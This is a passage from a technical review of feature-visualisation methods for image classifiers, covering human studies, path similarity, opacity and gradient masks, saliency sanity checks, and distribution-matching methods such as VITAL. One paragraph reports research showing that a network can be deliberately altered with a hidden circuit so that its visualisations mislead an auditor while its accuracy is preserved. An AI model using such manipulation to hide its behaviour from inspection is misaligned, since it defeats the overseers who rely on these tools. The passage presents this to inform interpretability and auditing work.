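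All of these visualisations came from the 2017 recipe or a close variant of it. MACO's images may be more helpful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that 174 participants in a similar study of output units did better with them.

### Clicking where a feature responds

Colin and colleagues also asked participants to study an explanation of a feature and then click on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers. In a second task, participants described the features in words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants across the two tasks.

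They scored each click against a heat map from RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of an image and records the effect on the response. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose heat is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and $p_\mu$ the same share for a pixel with average heat. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

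A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. Purely random clicks would average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below the mean. For a feature with a small hot area, 70% of the pixels might be below the mean. Random clicks would then average 0.4, so treating 0.5 as chance is slightly strict.

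The median scores ranged from 0.71 for DINOv2 to 0.86 for a transformer of about the same size trained on labelled images. Scoring the same clicks with a different attribution method lowered the scores by 0.06 to 0.14 but kept the order of the models broadly the same. People can therefore often point to the right area.

We can learn little about feature visualisations from this success, because every participant saw a MACO image together with nine photographs that strongly excite the feature and heat maps showing where it responds in those photographs. The heat maps may have been all they needed. To measure what the MACO image adds, an experiment would have to leave it out for some participants. Participants could probably also beat random clicks by clicking on the main object, just as choosing the copy that showed more of the main object beat random choice in the occlusion task.

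Some of the difficulty comes from the features rather than the explanations. Across the six models, scores were higher when the features' heat maps were more concentrated (rank correlation 0.91). When a feature responds to a large, diffuse area, the viewer has little to point at, however good the explanation is. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, as people were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, the model for which their clicks were least accurate.

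### Is repetition the reason?

These studies don't show how much of the poor performance comes from the copies that fill so many visualisations, because none of them varied the amount of repetition while keeping everything else the same. Repetition may have contributed, since both the occlusion task and the original experiment with pairs of photographs used images that maximise a channel's average response, the objective that most encourages copies.

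Participants found some of the synthetic images exhausting to interpret. The synthetic images also excited the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs, so they may show something that hardly occurs in ordinary images. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation once the response matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable features. They also suspected that some images of early layers were worse because of the term that makes the nine visualisations differ, and because nobody had tuned the settings for those layers.

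The blurred photographs in the occlusion task give some evidence against repetition as the main obstacle. Each photograph was sharp only in the region the channel responded to most, so it marked the location and contained no artificial copies. If people failed mainly because the references did not show where the channel responds, the group given these photographs should have done better than the group given unaltered ones, but it scored 66% and the other group scored 67%.

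That comparison is not decisive. The sharp square was 40% as wide as the image, large enough to contain a dog's whole head when only the eye matters. Blurring the rest may also have removed useful information. Still, the result suggests that people struggle later, when they have to recognise the same feature in a new photograph and judge how much of the response it accounts for.

A cleaner experiment would use the same channels and the same patched photographs for two groups. One group would see the full visualisation, and the other a single copy of the pattern, cut out and placed on a plain background. A difference in accuracy would then come from the other copies or their arrangement. Borowski and colleagues left another possible comparison, with images optimised for a single neuron, to future work, but those images would replace the other copies with a margin that barely affects the neuron's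 activation.

### Do visualisations and photographs excite the same units along the way?

People may also misread feature visualisations because the network processes them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on the class logits of Inception-V1 in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). If a visualisation of the "cat" logit shows what raises that logit in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do.

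For a given layer, they listed all its activations for one image, listed them again for another image, and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists. This correlation is 1 if both images rank the activations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They averaged it over three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), two photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and a visualisation with a photograph of its own class ($s_{\text{vis}}$). The path similarity of the layer is then

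$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}} .$$

The similarity score is 1 if a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of an unrelated class do. Comparing all the images would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers used ten random classes with ten visualisations each and only some of the possible pairs. They left out layers where $s_{\text{same}}$ and $s_{\text{diff}}$ were almost equal.

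The path similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. It had to rise at some point because the optimiser was maximising a unit at the end of the network. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation showed the same pattern. Unfamiliar content alone does not seem to explain the low similarity. Except in the last few layers, photographs from NINCO, a dataset with no ImageNet classes, were much more similar to others of their own class than the visualisations were to ImageNet photographs.

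The measure depends on both what an image contains and where it appears. It compares activations position by position, which in the first convolution means comparing 802,816 numbers, one for each of 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions. In the earlier example, a channel detects a bright pixel with dark neighbours in a row of 12 pixels. If one image has its bright pixel in position 3 and another in position 6, the two activation maps contain the same single response in different places. Their averages are identical, but their correlation is −1/11.

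Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, which lowers $s_{\text{same}}$. But photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, whereas the optimiser may place fragments of it everywhere, so repetition could partly explain the low path similarity. Averaging each channel over positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap comes from layout. Another test is whether the gap narrows for images optimised from a real photograph, which *Feature Accentuation* examined.

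Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately break the connection between a unit's visualisation and its behaviour. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that classifies the input as a photograph or a synthetic image and switches the output accordingly. The visualisations of the last layer could then show the features of other classes, or even the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no such classifier, made the visualisations of all 512 channels in a layer of ResNet-50 almost identical without changing its accuracy. An auditor who receives a network from someone with a reason to hide its behaviour therefore cannot rely on feature visualisations alone, although neither result means that ordinary networks behave like this.

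### What a maximum reveals about a function

The same paper proves that knowing which image maximises a unit guarantees very little about the unit's response to other images. The proof treats a unit as a function $f$ that gives a response between 0 and 1 to every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. It assumes that the viewer knows the unit's highest and lowest responses, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and an image that produces each. In practice, the viewer usually knows less about the maximum, because gradient ascent usually finds only a local one. The viewer may then use any rule to predict the response to all other images, and the error is the largest mistake on any of them.

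A viewer who always predicts the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem says that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same four known values for which the rule is wrong by at least

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2} .$$

An example with a single pixel shows why. Suppose the response is 0 when the pixel is 0 and 1 when the pixel is 1. One unit might stay at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.5, then climb steadily to 1. Another might climb steadily to 1 by the time the pixel reaches 0.5 and stay there. The four known values are the same for both units, but at 0.5 their responses are 0 and 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions consist of straight pieces, so a neural network with ordinary layers can reproduce them exactly.

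The result holds even if the viewer knows that $f$ is a trained neural network, or that it never decreases as pixels get brighter. If the viewer knows $f$ is convex, the unavoidable error is at least a quarter of the range. A known limit on how fast the response can change helps only if the limit is low. In most of these cases, the viewer cannot be sure whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

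One of the paper's cases, which bears directly on localisation, uses images of two pixels. Unit A responds to the brightness of the first pixel, $x_1$, and unit B responds to the darkness of the second, $1 - x_2$.

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The image in the first row minimises both units' responses, and the image in the second row maximises them. Someone who sees only these two images and the responses to them cannot tell which pixel a unit depends on.

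An image prior would help here. With a squared penalty on the distance from mid-grey, the best image for unit A leaves the second pixel grey, because changing it would increase the penalty without increasing the unit's activation. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that regularisation could make linear functions predictable from their extremes. No one has shown that a prior guarantees such predictability for deep units.

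The theorem is a worst-case result. It establishes that misleading pairs of functions exist, but the researchers leave open whether training often produces them. The theorem is therefore consistent with the experiments in which people predicted responses better than chance. A viewer's guesses may work for the units that training usually produces, but the visualisation doesn't show whether a given unit is one of them. For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

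Their theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand. To test this, they used human scores for 84 units of Inception-V1 from the 2023 study. They started gradient ascent from photographs and measured the angle by which the gradient turned between steps, since the gradient of a linear unit never turns. Units with smaller angles at the start tended to have higher scores (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, was not related to the scores, and the researchers regard the evidence as preliminary.

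## Can an opacity mask show which part of the visualisation matters?

An opacity mask hides the parts of a visualisation that seem unimportant to the unit. It can separate a single neuron's pattern from its surroundings if the pattern is compact. In a channel's visualisation, the mask's area depends on the method's settings rather than on the size of the pattern, and the mask may not isolate a single copy of it. When Fel and colleagues tested MACO's mask on people, those who saw the mask did no better than those who saw MACO's images without it.

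### Blanking the weakest pixels

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, noticed that pixels outside the main object rarely stay blank, because their gradients are seldom exactly zero. To show only the main object, they reset the weakest pixels to zero during optimisation. Their network takes images with the average training image subtracted, so a pixel set to zero has the average colour at that position.

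One version ranks the pixels by their norm over the three colours. Another ranks them by how much they contribute to the response. The direct way to measure a contribution is to set the pixel to zero and run the network again, but an image 227 pixels square would need 51,529 runs. Yosinski and colleagues therefore estimated it from the gradient:

$$C_p = \left|\sum_{c} x_{pc}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_{pc}}\right| ,$$

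where $p$ is the pixel and $c$ runs over its colours. Both versions blank every pixel below a chosen percentile. At the 90th percentile, a tenth of the pixels survive, whatever the unit detects. The network affects which pixels survive, but the researcher has already decided how many.

They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented one another. Three used clipping: one blanked 50% of the pixels by norm, one 20% by norm, and one 90% by contribution. They judged the fourth, which had no clipping, the best single choice and used it for most of their images. Clipping by norm at 50% gave a sparse set of important regions, but stronger clipping made the images harder to interpret.

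The contribution score also depends on which colour zero represents. In the 12-pixel example, neuron 6 responds to a bright pixel with dark neighbours. If zero means dark, pixel 6 contributes 2, while pixels 5 and 7 contribute nothing because they are already 0, the value clipping would give them. They still matter, since the neuron's response would fall if either became brighter.

### Optimising the opacity along with the image

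*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* avoids the choice of a replacement colour by changing the background all the time. Each pixel has an opacity $\alpha_p$ between 0 and 1 in addition to its three colours. Before the image enters the network, the method blends it with a background $B$:

$$O_p = \alpha_p I_p + (1-\alpha_p)B_p .$$

It draws a new random background at every step and adjusts both the colours and the opacities by gradient ascent. Left to itself, the optimiser would make the whole image opaque, so that the network always received its preferred input. The method therefore multiplies the response by the transparent share of the image:

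$$a(O)\,(1-\bar\alpha),$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the mean opacity.

With a fixed black background, a transparent pixel would be no different from a black one. The 12-pixel example shows the problem this would cause. Suppose the image has the best colours for neuron 6, and each background pixel has a random brightness, uniform between 0 and 1. The table gives the neuron's average response and, in brackets, that response multiplied by the share of the image that is transparent.

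| Opaque pixels | Black background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 (1.83) | 1 (0.92) |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 2 (1.50) | 2 (1.50) |
| All twelve | 2 (0) | 2 (0) |

The best mask shows only pixel 6 on a black background, but on random backgrounds it shows all three pixels that affect the neuron, including the two that have to be dark. The other nine become transparent, so a viewer can see which pixels matter.

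The product of the response and the transparent area needs no penalty weight. Making a pixel more opaque increases the product only if it raises the response by a larger percentage than it reduces the transparent area, so doubling all of a unit's responses would leave its mask unchanged. But the response has to be positive. If a class logit starts below zero, making the image more opaque raises the product towards zero, so the objective rewards opacity instead of penalising it.

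### What determines the area of the mask

Let $q$ be the opaque share of the image, and suppose that a neuron's response is $40q$ until $q$ reaches 0.25, then stays at 10. The product of the response and the transparent share, $1-q$, is $40q(1-q)$ up to that point and $10(1-q)$ beyond it. This product peaks at 7.5 when $q = 0.25$, so maximising it gives an opaque area that matches the size of the neuron's pattern.

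A channel's response keeps growing as the opaque area makes room for more copies of the pattern. If the response is $40q$, where $q$ is the opaque fraction of the image, then multiplying it by the transparent fraction gives $40q(1-q)$. This product peaks at $q = 0.5$, and would do so with any positive number in place of 40. Maximising it therefore makes half of the image opaque, whether the pattern is an eye that fits in fifty times or a face that fits in twice. The opaque half may consist of separate copies with transparent gaps, which would at least show a copy's outline, or of one solid region full of copies. The product is the same for both if they give the same response for the same area.

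The neuron's mask is also limited to half the image. If the response grows steadily until the opaque area reaches a share $s$ of the image, the best mask covers $s$ or one half, whichever is smaller. A pattern that needs three quarters of the image would lose a third of its area.

Real neurons rarely have such a definite boundary. If the influence of pixels on a neuron falls off as a Gaussian curve, and the neuron's response is proportional to the influence inside an opaque disc, we can calculate the disc that maximises the product. For a standard deviation of 20 pixels in a 224-pixel image, the disc covers about 15% of the image and contains about 94% of the influence. For 63 pixels, the average that Kim and colleagues measured in ResNet-50, the disc covers about 40% of the image but contains only about 64% of the influence within the frame. The disc's edge is where the penalty begins to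 outweigh the gain, and the pixels just outside it matter almost as much as those just inside. This model is rough because a deep neuron's response is not a simple sum over pixels.

An experimental version of the opacity channel in the Lucid library sets the area explicitly. It subtracts $10^4(q-0.25)^2$ from the response, where $q$ is the opaque share of the image, instead of multiplying the response. The best opaque share is then 0.252 for a channel with a response of $40q$, and 0.25 for a neuron whose response stops growing at a tenth of the image. The two masks are almost the same size, although the neuron's mask is two and a half times as large as its pattern. Multiplying would at least have given this neuron a mask of the right size.

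### Does the background matter?

According to *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, it made no meaningful difference whether the backgrounds came from real images or various kinds of noise, as long as they were random enough. The paper's images use smooth Gaussian noise as the background.

Lucid's developers also compared seven kinds of background on three channels of Inception-V1, including some optimised to lower the channel's response and others optimised to raise it. On the whole, backgrounds optimised to lower the response did no better than random noise, although they might be expected to give a tighter mask because the opaque part has to produce the response without help. They may even have enlarged the mask by encouraging opaque areas around the object, which keep the background away from it.

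This null result comes from comparing images by eye. Landmarks such as ears appeared in different places in each image, which made small differences hard to see. The developers tried to align the images by having them share some parameters, but the images were then almost identical. A better comparison would fix the colours of one finished visualisation, optimise only the opacity on each background and measure how much the masks overlap.

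Even with a good background, the opaque region only has to be sufficient for a strong response. Suppose a neuron responds fully to an eye on either the left or the right. The smallest opaque region that produces a full response then shows only one eye. In a photograph with both eyes, covering that eye would not change the response.

### MACO's mask

Fel and colleagues wanted to mark repeated patterns and unimportant elements without the extra programming and computation of an opacity channel. MACO optimises phases, but back-propagation has to pass through the pixels to reach them:

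$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial\varphi} = \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial\varphi}.$$

The gradient with respect to the pixels is therefore available at every step at no cost. MACO stores these gradients and averages them over the $T$ steps of the run:

$$M_p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_p}.$$

Pixels where the average is large become opaque, and the rest fade. VITAL later adopted the same mask.

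The paper compares this with SmoothGrad, a method for reducing the noise in gradient maps. SmoothGrad adds random noise to one image $N$ times and averages the resulting gradient maps:

$$E_{\text{sg}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial a(x+g_i)}{\partial x}, \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Those copies all show the same content, but MACO averages over 256 different images. The earliest ones contain little that the unit detects, so the mask reflects the whole run and not just the finished picture.

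The random crops probably affect the mask too, because a pixel outside the crop has no gradient in that step. With uniformly placed crops a quarter as wide as the image, the average would be four times as large at the centre as near a corner, even if the content in both places were equally important. Dividing each pixel's sum by the number of crops that included it would correct for this.

### What the unit needs, or what the optimiser changed?

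For plain gradient ascent on pixels, the average gradient has a simple meaning. Each step adds $\epsilon$ times the gradient to the image, so

$$M = \frac{x_T - x_0}{\epsilon T}.$$

The mask is then proportional to the finished image minus the starting noise, so it shows what the optimiser changed. This relation is not exact for MACO, where each step changes the phases and the change in a pixel also depends on the other pixels. Still, the paper describes the mask as marking the areas "modified/attended to by the model the most during the optimization process". The modified areas are not necessarily the areas that matter to the model.

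An opacity mask made from accumulated gradients can misrepresent which pixels matter when a unit requires two things at once. Suppose a unit's response is $x_1x_2$, where both pixels lie between 0 and 1. It responds fully when both are bright and not at all when either is dark, so both are equally necessary. The gradient is $x_2$ for the first pixel and $x_1$ for the second. If the starting noise has $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$, the first pixel's gradient is initially nine times as large. If the optimiser takes small steps and stops when both pixels reach 1, the accumulated gradients are 0.9 and 0.5. The mask would therefore show the first pixel nearly twice as strongly, only because it started darker. The imbalance would shrink if the optimiser kept running at the maximum, where the two gradients are equal.

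In other cases the gradient is a better guide than the image. When neuron 6 has a weight of 0.01 on pixels 3 and 9, the best image shows those pixels as bright as pixel 6. Their gradients are only 1/200 as large as pixel 6's, so a mask based on gradients would correctly make them almost transparent. The mask does not match the change in the image here, because the pixels stop changing once they reach their upper limit.

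A channel's gradients do not isolate one copy of the pattern. In the alternating 12-pixel image, the channel sum has a gradient of 2 at every bright pixel and −2 at every dark one, except for the dark pixel at the end, where it is −1. A mask based on the size of the gradient is therefore almost equally opaque everywhere and does not show where one copy ends and the next begins.

The ablation on FlexiViT gives only indirect evidence about what the mask hides. Removing the mask made the plausibility score somewhat worse but barely changed FID or the logit. Fel and colleagues conclude that the mask is mainly post-processing and has no significant effect on any of the scores.

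If the network received the masked images, the nearly unchanged logit could mean that the hidden parts contributed almost nothing to it, or only that the mask hid very little. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have to report how much of the image the mask hid and repeat the test with a mask that hides an equally large but different part.

### Did the mask help people?

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a version of the occlusion task, which shows two partly covered copies of each photograph. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. They randomly assigned people to one of four groups, which saw images from the 2017 recipe, MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, or no visualisations. They tested the output units for 19 ImageNet classes, such as peacock, obelisk and broccoli, in each of three networks. Each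 person completed 57 trials.

The researchers changed the original task because, in a pilot study with 42 people, even those who saw no visualisations were right in 83% of trials. They could do this because one of the two squares often covered only background. In the main study, one square was placed where it lowered the unit's response most, and the other covered a different object or another part of the same object. Participants therefore had to judge which object or part mattered, and a mask should help with that.

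The analysis compares the groups by the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. An increase of 0.69 doubles the odds.

| Comparison | Increase in log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with mask, against no visualisations | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| MACO without mask, against no visualisations | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| MACO with mask, against the 2017 recipe | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| MACO without mask, against the 2017 recipe | 0.66 | 0.13 |

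All four differences were statistically significant. The 2017 recipe did not differ significantly from no visualisations, and the two MACO groups did not differ significantly from each other. For example, if people without visualisations were right 60% of the time, these increases would mean about 75% with the mask and 79% without it.

The difference between the MACO groups is not significant, but it favours the images without the mask by 0.23. If its standard error is also about 0.13, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.02 in favour of the mask to 0.48 against it. The result is therefore compatible with the mask being harmful, but barely compatible with it being substantially helpful, at least for class logits in this task.

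One possible reason is that the mask marked the wrong areas. It may also have hidden context that helped people recognise the object, or it may have been accurate but unnecessary, if the unmasked images already showed clearly which object the unit responds to. A control group shown MACO images with a different unit's mask would help separate these explanations. If people did equally well with the wrong mask, the position of the opaque areas would not have mattered to them.

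### Sanity checks on attribution maps

MACO's mask is a kind of attribution map, and researchers have long debated how to tell whether such maps depend on the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first compares a trained network's map with the map from a copy with random weights, and the second compares it with the map from a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. If the map barely changes, it cannot explain what the network has learned.

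"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether gradient-based maps depend on a network's weights by replacing those of Inception v3 with random ones in 17 stages, from the output down. Plain gradient maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use the network at all. MACO's mask averages plain gradients, so it belongs to the family that passed the test.

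The results are less favourable to the contribution score that Yosinski and colleagues used for clipping, which is the absolute value of the pixel times its gradient. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied gradients by the input, a bird's outline remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but their absolute values still ranked the pixels similarly. Such a score can therefore follow the bright shapes in an image regardless of what the network computes. In a feature visualisation, the optimiser produced those shapes to activate the unit, but the score may still fail to rank them by importance.

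Their analysis of a very small network applies directly to channel visualisations. The network slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest, which is a channel objective. Its gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect the pixel to active neurons:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} \mathbf{1}\big[(w*x)_{i+k,\,j+l} > 0\big]\,w_{kl}.$$

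In a uniform area, nearby neurons are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes at edges, where some neurons switch on or off. Even a random filter therefore produces a gradient map that outlines the objects in a picture, and a viewer could mistake the outline for evidence about what the filter detects.

### Objections to the checks

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied to an earlier version of these findings. They examined integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. For handwritten digits on black, about 80% of the pixels are the same in both images, so they score zero for any network and push the rank correlation close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon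 as the output layer was randomised. They got about the same correlation by multiplying the digit by two unrelated random vectors. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero.

A map can also stay the same because the correct answer has not changed. If a photograph contains a single centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) therefore used tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from what a random network would highlight. In one task, each image combined two small pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked the relevant picture and passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the network, but suspect that this requirement is too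 weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that even a useless map can score very well on these checks. One common measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, which is near zero for unrelated noise. A method that outputs random noise therefore appears highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so this may explain part of the success of plain gradient maps. The objection also applies to MACO's mask, although averaging over many steps should remove some of the noise.

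They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised, because those layers cannot respond to a patch of lake if the lower layers do not respond to it. Guided backpropagation did badly in the randomisation test, but it clearly beat plain gradients when the researchers covered parts of the image and compared the scores with the effect on the output. That comparison is closer to a test of localisation, so a mask could do badly in a randomisation test and still find the regions that matter.

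*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) tries to repair the test by sampling to reduce the influence of noise, and proposes another version that avoids the biased similarity measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (January 2026) still used the original idea, but only as a complementary diagnostic. For one of its methods, the maps made before and after randomising the last three layers of a VGG16 network had a rank correlation of about 1.00. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative in practice.

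### How to test a mask on a visualisation

A randomisation test is harder to interpret for a feature visualisation than for a photograph, because the image changes along with the network. *Feature Accentuation* applied the test to its method, which optimises an image starting from a photograph. With trained weights, the method changed a picture of a junco towards each of four target classes. As more layers became random, it first changed the picture towards seemingly arbitrary targets and then stopped changing it, because the regulariser outweighed the unit's gradient. The visualisations evidently depend on the weights, but the test does not show whether a mask would mark the right part of them.

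To test MACO's mask separately, a researcher could save the 256 images from a normal run, pass the same images and crops through a randomised copy of the network, and average the new gradients into a second mask. If the two masks looked alike, MACO's mask would mostly reflect the images and crops.

Passing that test would still not show that the unit needs the opaque areas. The insertion test, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes for attribution maps, is more direct. It starts from a blurred image and records the response as pixels are restored in order of importance. For a visualisation, the most opaque pixels would come first, and a good mask would make the response rise quickly. The opposite test removes those pixels first, and a good mask would make the response fall quickly. In the example of the two eyes, showing one eye would restore the full response, but removing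 it would have no effect, so the two tests would show that either eye is enough. The mask should also do better than a plain disc of the same area in the middle of the image, since both the crops and the receptive fields favour the centre.

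## Can changing the optimisation target remove the repetition?

Changing the optimisation target can greatly reduce the repetition. The most successful methods search for an image whose activations resemble those that photographs produce, rather than for the highest possible response. The result usually contains one recognisable object, but the photographs determine part of what it shows.

### Starting from averaged photographs

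The first remedies changed the search but kept the objective. Nguyen and colleagues had traced repeated fragments, such as bodiless ostrich heads, to the gradient, and in 2016 they suspected a second cause. A class includes several kinds of image. Bell peppers, for example, can be red or green, whole or cut open. If nothing determines which kind to draw, different areas of the image may turn into fragments of different kinds.

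Their method, multifaceted feature visualisation, makes a separate image for each kind:

1. Pass the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through CaffeNet, and record the 4,096 activations of its second-to-last layer for each one.
2. Compress each record to 50 numbers and then to a point on a plane, so that similar photographs lie close together.
3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
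5. Run ordinary activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise.

The average image supplies blurry colours and a rough outline, and the optimiser fills in the details. The resulting images had more natural colours and more coherent objects, but some fragments still recurred, as expected when the objective still rewards copies. In one test, the researchers maximised the "fishing reel" output, starting from blends of two photographs. Some runs settled on a fish on grass, and the optimiser then added more fish instead of reels.

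The starting image sometimes has less influence. For one unit in a hidden, fully connected layer, the search ended at something like a turtle with goggles whether it started from faces or from cars. For class outputs and convolutional layers, the result usually stayed close to the starting image. Researchers can therefore start from several unrelated average images and look for features that the results share, since these are more likely to come from the unit.

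### Favouring the centre

In the same work, Nguyen and colleagues introduced centre-biased regularisation, which is designed to produce one central object. In early trials, very strong smoothing had given them a single blurred object in the middle of the image. The method starts from such an image and sharpens it in five phases.

The first three phases have 150 steps each. From one phase to the next, the smoothing weakens, the learning rate falls from 11 to 6 to 1, and the image grows from 227 to 272 to 327 pixels wide. The network's input stays 227 pixels wide, so the network receives random crops of the larger images, with each crop's centre inside a small square in the middle of the image. The fourth phase changes only the central region, for 30 steps. The fifth allows crops anywhere for 10 steps, to even out the sharpness.

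The early smoothing suppresses small fragments before they can develop, and the low learning rates afterwards make new ones unlikely to form. The researchers saw far fewer repeated fragments, though they judged this from examples and did not count copies. They also say the method cannot guarantee that an image will contain only one object.

A viewer can't learn anything about position from this gain, because the researcher chose the centre. For the "milk can" class, centre bias alone produced a single can with no setting. When the search started from an average of 15 milk-can photographs, the result was a milk can on a table. The unit may respond to tables, but the result can't show that, because the averaged image already contained a blurry brown surface.

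### Matching means and variances

A more direct approach is to penalise activations that are unusual for photographs. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, did this with a method called DeepInversion. They wanted synthetic images for training a new network when the original training data were unavailable. DeepInversion minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x,k) + R(x) + \alpha\sum_l\Big(\lVert\mu_l(x)-\hat\mu_l\rVert + \lVert\sigma^2_l(x)-\hat\sigma^2_l\rVert\Big).$$

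The first term is low when the network assigns the image to class $k$, and $R$ penalises rough and intense images. In the last term, $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma^2_l(x)$ are the means and variances of each channel in layer $l$, taken over all positions and a batch of synthetic images. The values with hats are running averages from the network's training. Many convolutional networks store these averages in their batch normalisation layers to standardise activations, so DeepInversion needs no photographs.

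Keeping the mean response near its usual value directly discourages repeated copies of a pattern. In the earlier 12-pixel example, the mean response is 1/6 for one bright pixel and 1 for the alternating image. If one bright pixel were typical, the alternating image would incur a large penalty.

The constraint applies to the batch as a whole, so one image can contain many copies if others contain few. Different sets of activations can also have the same mean and variance. For example, six responses of 2 and six of 0 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, as do one response of 4, eight of 1 and three of 0. The penalty is therefore the same for six equal copies as for one strong response on a weak background.

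Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler (2021), in *In the light of feature distributions*, make a similar criticism of style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another by matching their distributions of activations. They found that most methods align the distributions only partially. Matching them more closely reproduced the style more faithfully and separated it better from the picture's content. This separation is useful for style transfer but is a limitation for feature visualisation, because the position of things is part of the content.

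### How VITAL matches whole distributions

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, matches the complete distribution of each channel's activations, using a sorting technique from style transfer. It works as follows:

1. Choose reference images. For a class, these are 50 random training photographs of that class. For an intermediate unit, they are the 50 patches of training photographs that give the highest average response, no two from the same photograph.
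2. For each channel in a few chosen layers, list the activations at all positions for each reference image and sort the list. Average the sorted lists rank by rank.
3. Sort the same channel's activations for the synthetic image, which starts as noise, and note the rank of every position.
4. Give each position a target, which is the averaged reference value of the same rank.
5. Change the pixels to reduce the mean squared difference between activations and targets, then sort again and repeat.

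If $z_i$ is the activation at position $i$ and $t_r$ the averaged reference value of rank $r$, the loss for a channel with $n$ positions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_i - t_{\text{rank}(i)}\big)^2 .$$

VITAL sums these losses over channels and layers. In some settings it also penalises total variation and the squared norm. No term in the loss directly rewards a high response from the unit.

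A channel with six positions and two reference photographs is enough to show the effect:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Synthetic image | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Target | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The photographs' sorted responses are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 9 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 7, and their averages, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 8, are the targets. The synthetic image has three strong responses, while each photograph has only one. Its strongest response, at position 4, already equals its target. The other two have targets of 2 and 1, and together they contribute 50 of the total squared error of 55. Gradient descent therefore weakens two of the three copies, whereas a channel objective would have strengthened all three.

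The remaining response is at position 4, where neither photograph has its peak. All 120 distinct arrangements of the six target values give a loss of zero, so sorting limits how many strong responses there are but not where they occur.

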